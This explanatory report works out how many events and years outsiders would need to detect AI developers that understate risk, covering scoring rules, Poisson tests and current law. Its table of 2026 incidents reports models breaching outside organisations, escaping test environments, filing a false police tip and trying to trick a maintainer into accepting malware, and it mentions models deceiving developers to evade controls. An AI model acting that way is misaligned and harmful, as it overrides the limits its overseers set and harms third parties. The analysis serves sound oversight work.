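# How long it takes to tell honest from optimistic AI risk forecasts when developers and events are few

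## What would developers forecast, and how would they be scored?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and legislators worry that these models could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. Under some proposals for governing these companies, someone would state the probability that a particular harm will occur within a particular period, a regulator would use that number to decide what the company may do, and observers would later compare the forecasts with what happened.

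That comparison is hard because there are few frontier developers and few relevant events in a year, so luck can make a poor forecaster look good. A developer that habitually states a third of the true risk might go years without a visible failure. How long outsiders must wait to tell it from an honest developer depends partly on what the forecasts are about.

### From catastrophes to precursor events

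Forecasts of catastrophe itself are nearly useless for checking a developer's accuracy. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when the true chance is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the developer is right and about 90% if the true risk is ten times higher, so a decade without one hardly helps to show which figure is correct. Only a catastrophe would quickly distinguish the two, and by then the forecast would have failed to serve its purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same gap in risk modelling, where historical data on unlikely but severe AI risks are sparse or absent.

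Precursor events are of interest because they happen often enough to check forecasts against. They are harmful or near-harmful events less severe than a catastrophe, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, builds a regulatory scheme on this idea. An outside body would run several forecasting models, called "evaluators", with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would forecast how likely specific dangerous events are at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months if current or planned work goes ahead. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Because catastrophes are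 too rare to test the evaluators, they would also forecast "validation events" that resolve more often: model release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs of autonomous replication, and persuasion test results.

A forecast can be scored only if people agree afterwards on what happened. Resolving a forecast means settling, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the event occurred. "A serious security failure next year" does not resolve cleanly, since two readers can disagree about "serious". Abaluck therefore specifies five components for every forecast. The table shows his example of a biological disaster alongside a precursor event invented for this report in the same format.

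| Component | Abaluck's example | A precursor event |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The developer keeps its newest model in use throughout 2027 |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An outsider copies the model's weights without permission |
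| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 | By December 31, 2027 |
| Scope | Worldwide | The developer's own systems and those of its cloud suppliers |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access did much to bring it about | None required: the model is what the outsider takes |

The proposal is of limited use here for two reasons. First, the forecasts come from outside evaluators rather than developers, partly because Abaluck thinks the companies have too little incentive to reduce existential risk. He reads ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, as showing that the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), so he wants the evaluators tested against humans before anyone relies on them. Second,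 the validation events differ in kind, and a forecaster can be excellent at predicting release dates but very poor at predicting weight theft. Good results on easy, frequent questions raise confidence in general forecasting skill, but they are weak evidence about whether someone understates harm.

Forecasts that are conditional on deployment can also go unscored. If the regulator stops a deployment because the forecast risk is high, the forecast never resolves, so the forecasts that get scored are mostly those that predicted low risk.

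*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to score forecasts, including developers' own, without using events. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, on how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model of a given size. The Bayesian Truth Serum would set the respondents' pay. Each respondent answers and also predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns more when it is more common than the group predicted. For example, respondents who pick a figure do well if 30% of the group picks it but the group expected only 15% to. In theory, each respondent then does best by answering honestly, provided they expect a large enough majority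 of the others to do so.

Trout says that a developer who pays the fee has an incentive to underreport and can expect other developers to do the same. He proposes making the survey payout much larger, leaving a developer's own estimate out of the calculation of its fee, and having independent experts vastly outnumber developers on the panel. He also asks for more empirical tests of the method. Even if the method works, it rewards respondents for agreeing with honest colleagues rather than for predicting events correctly, so it would leave no track record to check. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whose work Trout discusses, suggested that courts instead add punitive damages for harms that correlate with uninsurable catastrophes. Trout objects that good correlates may be hard to find. The same objection applies to precursor events, which are similar to these correlated harms.

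### What the law requires now

The most relevant law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, so they are natural precursor events.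 None of the six main duties in that account requires developers to state a numeric probability.

Outsiders could not easily do the scoring themselves either. According to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by Plural Policy, the bill lets developers submit the risk summaries confidentially and exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill under Representative Obernolte's name, would go further in most respects. Its draft of July 22, 2026 includes quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports within 72 hours, and, for the largest developers, assessments by licensed independent organisations at least every six months. It defines acceptable risk mitigation by weighing the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and risks. But its provisions on transparency, reporting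 and verification do not require developers to put numbers on those probabilities, or require anyone to score the numbers later. The government's yearly report on incidents would be anonymous and aggregated, so readers could not match events to the developers that had forecast them. The bill prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that developers publish with new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This is a weak check on optimism, because a developer that gave an event a 3% chance has not made a false statement if the event occurs.

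European rules come closest to asking for probabilities. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code has them estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that these estimates can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and that the Code's own examples include a cell in a risk matrix that reads "unlikely" as well as a percentage range. An estimate of "unlikely" can't be scored because it gives no number. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Code's signatories have discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry view, though these were forecasts of when models might reach dangerous capabilities,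 not of harm.

Developers had not adopted scored forecasts voluntarily by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its models of how harm might occur, and none expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Scored forecasts by developers therefore remain a proposal, and none of California's law, the EU Code or the main provisions of the federal bill would produce them.

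### How a forecast earns a score

For one yes/no forecast, r is the probability the developer reports, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the two:

Brier = (r − y)²

Lower is better. A developer that reports 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the developer gave to what happened:

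Log = ln(r) if y = 1, and ln(1 − r) if y = 0

Higher scores are better here, and zero is perfect. The same 10% forecast scores about −2.30 if the event happens and −0.11 if it does not. The two scoring rules treat very small probabilities differently.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show it. If the developer believes the probability is p and reports r, its expected score is

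p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the best choice is r = p. Some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If a regulator used the distance between r and y instead of its square, the expected penalty would be p + r(1 − 2p). A developer would then do best by reporting zero for any event with a probability below one half, which includes all rare harms.

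Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. If a developer gives a hundred separate events a probability of 10% each and about ten of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. Three forecasts are too few to show whether a developer is well calibrated.

### Why a developer might report low

A proper scoring rule makes honesty a developer's best strategy only if the developer cares about nothing but the score. A developer that reports its risk to a regulator usually also wants permission to deploy. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies this situation in general terms, with a reporter that is rewarded both for accuracy, through a proper score, and through the decision that its report triggers. The paper mentions a regulator's authorisation of a self-reported risk assessment as one case.

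In their model, the agent reports the chance that an action will succeed, and higher reports are more likely to win approval. For a risk report, lower numbers are. Under the Brier score, shading a report by some amount increases the developer's penalty, on average, by the square of that amount. Halving the distortion cuts the added penalty to a quarter, so wherever a slightly lower number makes approval slightly more likely, some shading benefits the developer. A regulator could remove the temptation by making approval independent of the report, but then there would be little reason to collect it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, whenever perfect screening is possible, the approval rule that serves the regulator best always creates an incentive to misreport in some cases.

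Their remedy is to set a stricter threshold that allows for the distortion. Suppose a regulator wants to approve models with at most a 10% chance of a harmful event, and approval is worth 0.0025 to the developer, on a scale where the worst possible Brier score is 1. A developer that believes the risk is 10% will report as low as 5% to win approval, but no lower, because the expected scoring penalty for reporting 5% is (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025. If the regulator approves only reports of 5% or below, it therefore approves the developers that believe their risk is at most 10%. But every developer that believes its risk is between 5% and 10% now reports exactly 5%, which distorts any later comparison of the forecasts with events.

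The numbers in that example are generous. At a 10% bar, reporting zero worsens the developer's score by only 0.01 on average. If approval is worth more than that, no cut-off can work under the Brier score, because developers above the bar can report zero risk. Preventing this would require a penalty of more than a hundred times the value of approval when a developer reports zero and the event happens, which is hard to imagine for a flagship model. Under the logarithmic score, a workable cut-off always exists because the penalty grows without limit as the report approaches zero, though the cut-off may be extremely close to zero.

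This theory assumes a reporter that maximises the sum of two payoffs, and it is not evidence that any developer shades its numbers. It does explain why detection matters. Lovén and Tarkoma remark that a low report from a risky developer looks just like an honest report from a safer one, and that the number of outcomes needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the distortion, so half the distortion takes four times as many outcomes to detect. They use "calibrated" for a report that matches the reporter's own belief, so a developer that sincerely underestimates its risk would pass their test but fail the frequency test above.

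### The running example

Suppose a developer makes twelve forecasts of precursor events over three years, each with a probability of one in twelve. The reported count, R, is the sum of the probabilities in a developer's own forecasts over a period. Here R = 1, meaning the forecasts imply one expected event.

Suppose each event really has a probability of one in four. Then the true expected number is three events in three years, or one a year. The optimism factor, k, is the true event rate divided by the reported rate, so here k = 3. An accurate developer has k = 1. The expected number of events is k times R, but the actual number varies by chance, and a developer with k = 3 can easily see one event or none.

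An outsider's test of such a developer can make two kinds of error: flagging an accurate reporter or missing an optimistic one. In the simplest test, the developer gives a single event a probability of 5%, and the outsider flags the developer if the event happens. The false alarm rate, the chance of flagging an accurate reporter, is then 5%, which is the standard used below unless otherwise stated. If the developer has k = 3, the event's true probability is 15%. The test's power, the chance that it flags an optimistic reporter, is therefore also 15%, so it would miss this developer 85% of the time.

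The same forecast gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the event happens, the ratio is 15% to 5%, or 3 to 1 in favour of optimism. If it does not, the ratio is 95% to 85%, or about 1.1 to 1 in favour of accuracy. An event therefore shifts the judgement much more than a period without one, but a regulator will mostly see periods without one.

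The obvious response is to gather more forecasts and pool them, which means combining events of several types, or from several developers, into one test or estimate. Three developers that each report R = 1 have a pooled reported count of 3. If all three understate risk by a factor of three, the outsider should expect nine events in total, compared with three from a single developer.

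## How many events does it take to expose an optimistic reporter?

If a developer reports a third of the true rate, an outsider needs about nine actual events for an 80% chance of exposing it. By then the developer's forecasts will have added up to about three events. The outsider needs about eighteen events if the developer reports half the true rate, and three or four if it reports a tenth. The test behind these figures uses only the reported count, R, and the number of events that actually happened, x.

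### From many forecasts to one count

Suppose a developer has made many forecasts of rare events, and an outsider wants to compare two hypotheses: the forecasts are accurate, or every event is k times as likely as the developer reported. Each forecast contributes a likelihood ratio to the comparison.

If an event with reported probability r happens, the ratio is kr/r = k. The r cancels, so the event counts equally whether the developer reported 1% or 5%. If the event does not happen, the ratio is (1 − kr)/(1 − r). For small r, this is close to e^(−(k−1)r), which is slightly below 1.

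If the events are independent, so that one does not make another more or less likely, the outsider can multiply the ratios. The x events that happened contribute k^x. Each event that did not happen contributes e^(−(k−1)r), and because the exponents add up, all of these together contribute about e^(−(k−1)R). The whole record therefore gives

Likelihood ratio = k^x · e^(−(k−1)R)

Only the number of events matters, not which ones happened or in what order. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* for forecasts that divide a region into cells and give every cell the same probability. The only part of the data that affects the gap between two such forecasts' average scores is the number of cells that had an earthquake.

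### The exact test

To judge whether x is suspiciously high, the outsider needs to know how much x varies by luck. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when there are many independent opportunities for an event and each has a small chance. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly x events is

P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

where x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes in epidemiology, lists deaths from horse kicks, needle-stick injuries and flying-bomb hits among the counts to which people have applied it. Adding independent Poisson counts gives another Poisson count, even if their means differ, so the outsider can add up different kinds of event from different years. For an accurate developer m = R, and for an optimistic one m = kR.

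The test flags the developer if x reaches a threshold, which is the smallest number of events that an accurate developer would reach or exceed at most 5% of the time. Cancer researchers use this test to decide whether a group of workers has had more deaths than expected from national rates. *Design Considerations*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), describes the method. R corresponds to the number of deaths expected from national rates, and k corresponds to the group's relative risk.

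In the running example, R = 1 and k = 3 over three years.

| Events in three years | Chance of at least this many if accurate (m = 1) | Chance of at least this many if k = 3 (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |

Three events are too few to flag a developer, because an accurate developer would have three or more 8% of the time. The threshold is therefore four, and the optimistic developer reaches it only 35% of the time. If the optimistic developer had exactly as many events as its true risk implies, it would pass the test.

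The Poisson figures are approximate, because there are only twelve forecasts and a probability of one in twelve is not very small. Calculating directly from the twelve forecasts gives a false alarm rate of 1.4% instead of 1.9%, and the power is still 35%. The error in any probability from the Poisson approximation is at most the sum of the squares of the individual event probabilities, so the approximation improves as the events get rarer.

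After nine years at the same rates, R = 3 and the true expected number is nine. The threshold rises to seven events and the power to 79%. The next table shows results for other reported counts and degrees of optimism.

| Reported count R | Events needed for a flag | Actual false alarm rate | Power if k = 2 | Power if k = 3 | Power if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 35% | 73% |
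| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% | 93% |
| 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% | 79% | 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 85% | more than 99% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% | 93% | more than 99% |

A developer that reports half its true risk is hard to detect even at R = 5, where its reports imply five expected events but the true expected number is ten. The test's power is then only 54%.

With small counts, the ratio of actual to reported events is misleading, so the test is still needed. In 1989 the *Montreal Gazette* reported that children born near a nuclear power station on Lake Huron had 3.5 times the normal rate of leukaemia. McGill University works backwards from the published figures and finds that the ratio rested on two cases, when 0.57 would be expected at the normal rate. The chance of two or more cases at that rate was 11%. Near another station, at Pickering, there were 18 cases when 12.8 would be expected, a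 ratio of only 1.4, which the article left to its last paragraph. But the chance of 18 or more cases at the normal rate was about 10%, so the two results were about equally surprising.

The same notes include a table of confidence intervals, which give the range of k consistent with a record. With three events, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77, so if R = 1, k could be anywhere from about 0.6, which would make the developer a pessimist, to about 8.8. Nine events with R = 3 narrow the range to between 1.4 and 5.7. The outsider then has good evidence that the developer is optimistic, but still doesn't know whether it understates its risk by a third or by a factor of five.

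The 5% false alarm rate also holds only if the outsider chose the developer, the events and the period before seeing the record. McGill University gives the example of a school in Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, that made the news because it had six pairs of identical twins among 375 pupils. The chance of six or more pairs in a given school of that size is about 0.2%, but among a thousand such schools about two would have them. Similarly, if an outsider tests ten accurate developers that each have R = 1, the chance of flagging at least one is about 17%. An outsider who checks the record every month and stops as soon as it looks bad will also raise more false alarms, unless the thresholds allow for the repeated checks.

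### A formula for the number of events

The exact test requires a new calculation for every R and k. Taking the square root of the count gives a simpler formula. In *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts*, Baguley recommends this approach for "quick and dirty" sample-size calculations.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean m is √m. Near m, a change of 1 in the count changes its square root by about 1/(2√m), so the standard deviation of the square root is about √m × 1/(2√m) = 1/2, whatever the mean. The square root is also roughly normally distributed, so the outsider can use the bell curve.

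If the developer is accurate, √x is centred on about √R. A value from a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre only 5% of the time, so the outsider flags the developer if

√x ≥ √R + 1.645/2

If the developer is optimistic, √x is centred on about √(kR) instead. For 80% power, that centre must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold:

√(kR) = √R + (1.645 + 0.842)/2

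Collecting the terms in R and squaring gives

R = 1.55 / (√k − 1)²

The expected number of actual events is then kR. The table below compares the formula with the exact test.

| Optimism factor k | Reported count R, by the formula | Expected actual events kR | Smallest R with 80% power in the exact test | Events needed for a flag at that exact R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 | 46 | 30 | 40 |
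| 2 | 9 | 18 | 9.1 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 2 |

The formula is close to IARC's exact figures when optimism is moderate. With a reported count of 9, the exact test has 80% power against k = 2.01, and the formula gives 2. With a reported count of 1, the exact test has 80% power only against k = 5.52, while the formula gives about 5. According to the chapter, the formula is inadequate only for very small studies where the expected relative risk is large. The last two rows of the table are such cases, so the exact columns are safer to use there.

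The number of events needed to detect optimism rises steeply as the optimism gets milder. Detecting a developer that understates its risk by a factor of k = 1.1 would take a reported count of about 650. When k is close to 1, the number of events needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between k and 1, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's paper.

Stricter standards also require more events. For k = 3, raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about 12 actual events instead of 8.7. Keeping the power at 80% but lowering the false alarm rate to 1% takes about 14. A regulator that wanted to penalize a flagged developer might well prefer the lower false alarm rate, but it would have to wait longer for enough events.

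All of these figures depend on a guess about k. Gentile and Sambucini (2023), in *Exact sample size determination for a single Poisson random sample*, suggest averaging the power over a range of plausible values when planning a clinical trial. Suppose an outsider thinks an optimistic developer is equally likely to have k = 2, 3 or 5. At R = 3 the power is 39%, 79% or 99%, which averages 73%. The average is lower than the 79% at k = 3 because power drops more at k = 2 than it rises at k = 5.

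The developer's own forecasts fix R exactly, so only the actual count is subject to luck. If the outsider compared the developer with a similar company instead, both counts would vary, so the outsider would need more events. *SSiz2Counts Tab*, a set of sample-size tables from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives the numbers for such comparisons. To tell a rate from one twice as high, with the same false alarm rate and power as here, each group needs enough observation for 17 to 20 expected events at the lower rate, compared with 9 when R is fixed. IARC likewise finds that using a comparison group of equal size roughly doubles the number of expected events needed. Since researchers must then follow two groups, they need about four times as many people in total.

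### Why power moves in steps

In the formula, power rises smoothly as R grows, but the exact test's threshold moves in steps because events come in whole numbers.

The outsider can flag a reporter after four events as long as R is no higher than about 1.37. Just below that point, the power against k = 3 is 59%. Just above it, the threshold rises to five events and the power drops to 39%, even though the record is slightly longer. The power then climbs to 70% as R approaches 1.97, where the threshold rises to six and the power falls to 54%. The threshold jumps because it must be a whole number. No whole number gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5% for the values of R in the earlier table, so the test uses the next one up, and the actual rates there are all below 5%.

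Gentile and Sambucini find the same sawtooth pattern in trials that count medical events. In their example, a standard treatment leads to two events per patient, and the researchers hope to show that a new one leads to 1.6. A trial with 72 patients has about 81% power. Adding one patient reduces the power to 79%, and it stays at 80% or above only from 75 patients on. They recommend choosing the smallest sample size from which the power stays at or above the target.

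For a developer with k = 3, the exact test first reaches 80% power at R = 3.03, drops back to 77% just after R = 3.29, and stays above 80% from about R = 3.4. Under the cautious rule, the outsider should therefore plan for about ten actual events instead of nine. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about k, so the formula is still good enough for most planning.

### Why more forecasts do not help

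Since events are scarce, a regulator might ask for more forecasts instead. The developer in the running example could forecast every day whether a precursor event will happen that day. It would give each day a probability of about 0.09%, and after three years it would have made 1,095 forecasts rather than twelve.

But those forecasts still add up to R = 1, so the threshold is still four events and the power is still about 35%. A quiet day has a likelihood ratio of about 0.998, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it, and learns only as much from a thousand quiet days as it did before from three quiet years. Daily forecasts could show whether the developer knows which days are more dangerous, but they would not show any sooner whether its forecasts are too low overall.

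In the Chinese University of Hong Kong's tables, when the two event rates fall from 1 and 2 per unit of observation to 0.001 and 0.002, the sample needed in each group grows from 17–20 units to 17,158–19,637, but the expected number of events barely changes. McGill University advises students to plan studies by the number of events, because that number ultimately determines the precision.

Serafini and colleagues give an example with 10,000 forecasts, in which each cell of a map has a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. That chance is comparable to estimates made for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. One forecaster reports the true probability and another reports a third of it, which makes the second a reporter with k = 3 and R = 3.3. The expected number of cells with an earthquake is ten, but their method identifies the true forecast as better only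 21% to 30% of the time, depending on the scoring rule.

The Poisson test would do better on the same data. It would flag the low forecaster at eight earthquakes, with a power of 78%. The Poisson test checks only whether the low forecast is too low. Serafini and colleagues build a 95% confidence interval for the difference in expected scores, and they prefer the higher forecast only if the whole interval is on its side of zero. Their method needs at least 12 or 13 earthquakes because the data must show that the truth is closer to the higher forecast than to the lower one, as measured by the scoring rule. A regulator might reasonably insist on this stricter test before replacing a developer's forecast with a rival one, but it is stricter than necessary for detecting optimism.

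They also recommend checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts at all. A regulator could run the same check before launching a scoring scheme, using only the developers' reported counts and the smallest k it wants to detect.

### What each event is worth

The test gives a yes or no answer at the end of a period, while the likelihood ratio shows how the evidence builds up along the way. In the running example, with k = 3, each event triples the odds that the developer is optimistic. R increases by 1/3 each year, which multiplies the odds by e^(−2/3), or about 0.51. A year with no events therefore roughly halves the odds, and a year with one event raises them by about half.

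After three years, the ratios are as follows.

| Events in three years | Likelihood ratio, k = 3 against accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 33 |

Three events are too few for the test to flag the developer, but they are still 3.7 times more probable if the developer has k = 3 than if it is accurate. (The ratio is 4.4 for the twelve forecasts themselves, without the rare-event approximation.) The record is therefore mild evidence of optimism, and the lack of a flag doesn't show that the developer is accurate.

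The opposite mistake is also possible. Seven events after nine years are enough for a flag, since an accurate developer would see at least seven only 3.4% of the time. But seven is fewer than the nine events expected if k = 3, and the likelihood ratio favoring k = 3 over accuracy is only 5.4. With nine events, the ratio is 49. How much either ratio should change a regulator's view depends on its prior odds, meaning how likely it thought optimism was before seeing the record.

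The ratio also depends on which k the outsider compares with accuracy. Three events with R = 1 favour k = 3 over accuracy, but they favour accuracy over k = 10 by about 8 to 1, because a developer that reported a tenth of its risk should have had about ten events. A record with no events is much stronger evidence against gross optimism than against mild optimism. Three years without an event favour accuracy over k = 3 by about 7 to 1, but over k = 1.5 by only about 1.6 to 1.

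### When events come in clusters

Both the test and the likelihood ratio assume independent events. IARC warns that many real counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which makes any power calculation less precise than it looks. For example, deaths in plane crashes are not independent, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. McGill University asks its students whether the yearly number of these deaths follows a Poisson distribution, and adds that the number of crashes may come closer.

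Precursor events could cluster for similar reasons. Thieves who find a weakness in a developer's systems may use it more than once, and a flaw in one model may cause several incidents before anyone fixes it. In an extreme case where incidents always come in pairs, an accurate developer with R = 1 expects half a pair in three years. It has a 9% chance of at least two pairs, which would reach the threshold of four incidents, compared with 1.9% if incidents are independent. The likelihood ratio would also be wrong, since each pair would multiply the odds by nine although the outsider has learned of only one new failure.

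The outsider can reduce the problem by counting causes instead of incidents, so that three thefts through the same weakness count as one event. The forecasts must also count causes, and the rule for what counts as one cause must be set before the first incident. Otherwise a developer could argue afterward that its four incidents had a single cause.

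## How many years is that for the developers that exist?

Exposing a developer that reports a third of its true risk would take about nine years at one precursor event a year, and about 43 years at one every five years. The incidents that became public in 2026 suggest a rate of roughly one to four events per developer per year, depending on what counts as an event. Few if any of those incidents would count under California's law.

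### How many developers would a regulator score?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Twenty companies had agreed to publish such a policy, sixteen of them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Some of the twelve are better suited to scoring than others. Nine of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Cohere's does not, and the risks it covers include discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are far from catastrophic.

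California's SB 53 has a computing threshold as well as the $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties. According to the National Law Review, the law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. NVIDIA easily passes the revenue threshold, but the law covers it only if it also meets the computing threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the decisions California has to make as it puts the law into practice.

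In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) over the risk that people will lose control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. The list of defendants gives a rough idea of the core group of developers, and a regulator might reasonably start with those five.

The number of developers affects how often an outsider will wrongly accuse one of them, but not how long it takes to expose any given one, since each has its own forecasts and events.

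### What happened in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during training or testing. The table lists these breaches and some related incidents, mainly from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The entry about forms on a government website comes from an earlier version of the same article, Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

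| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breach of Hugging Face, an AI company | July | July 21 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Unexpected use of several US government websites | Not stated | September 25 | 0 |
| OpenAI, according to the research lab Transluce | Failed attack on a US Education Department website | Not stated | September 25 | 0 |
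| Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations | Not stated | July 30 | 3 |
| Anthropic | False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Forms submitted on a government website | Not stated | October 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Attempt to trick a software maintainer into accepting malware | Summer | October 23 | 0 |
| Google | Breaches of three companies | May | September 18 | 3 |
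| Meta | Breach of one company | Not stated | August 5 | 1 |

That makes nine breached organisations: two for OpenAI, three each for Anthropic and Google, and one for Meta. Transluce also found failed attacks on Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Such events can't count for or against any developer's forecasts until someone establishes whose model was responsible.

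The true number of incidents is probably higher than the table shows. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions attacks on banks, which do not appear in the table. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The announcement does not list them, so an outsider could not use it to count incidents for each developer.

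Several of the incidents took months to come to light. The Medicare breach became public 14 weeks after it happened, and Google didn't confirm its May breaches until September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. If both companies had made forecasts for the second quarter of 2026, an outsider who settled them on June 30 would have recorded no breaches for either. A scoring scheme would have to keep forecasts open for some months after the period ends, which adds to the wait.

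The count also depends on how hard a developer looks for breaches. Anthropic found its three by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. If another developer had as many breaches but reviewed fewer runs, it might find only one, and its forecasts would then look more accurate than they were.

### From events to years

For 80% power, the sample-size formula requires 18 actual events if k = 2, 8.7 if k = 3 and 3.3 if k = 10. The wait for one developer, in years, is the required number of events divided by the number of actual events per year.

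| Actual events for one developer | Years if k = 2 | Years if k = 3 | Years if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 90 | 43 | 17 |
| One a year | 18 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Four a year | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The first column gives the true rate, which the outsider does not know in advance. A developer with k = 10 that actually has one event every five years would forecast one every fifty years. It is easier to expose than a developer with k = 2 because it forecasts almost no events, so two or three are enough to contradict its forecasts.

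The table assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. It also allows a one in five chance that the test misses an optimistic developer. With one actual event a year, an outsider using the exact test after five years would have 38% power against k = 2, 56% against k = 3 and 88% against k = 10.

Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. Even if the first policy had included numeric forecasts of precursor events, its developer would have only about a three-year record by late 2026. At one event a year, that is just about long enough to detect a developer that reports a tenth of its true risk. Detecting one that reports half would take until about 2041.

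### What counts as one event

The rate of incidents in 2026 depends on the counting rule. The next table treats the year's incidents as one year's record for the four developers and assumes the rate continues. The last total is a minimum because it counts only two of the several US government websites in OpenAI's disclosure, those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

| What counts as one event | Total in 2026 | Average per developer | Years if k = 2 | Years if k = 3 |
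|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the breaches that a developer disclosed together | 5 | 1.25 | 14 | 6.9 |
| Each organisation breached | 9 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Each breach, failed attack or other unintended contact | At least 15 | At least 3.75 | At most 4.8 | At most 2.3 |

For k = 3, the wait is closer to seven years than to the four that come from counting every breached organisation, because breaches that share a cause are not independent events. Anthropic's three breaches all happened in the same type of cybersecurity exercise, and Google's three all came from tests of its model's hacking ability. Even seven years may be too short, because the same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at several developers.

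The third rule has a different weakness. A false tip that the police website marked as spam is much less serious than a breach of another company's servers, so skill at forecasting one is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the other. And if a developer forecasts only breaches but the outsider also counts failed attacks, the developer's forecasts will soon look optimistic even if they are accurate.

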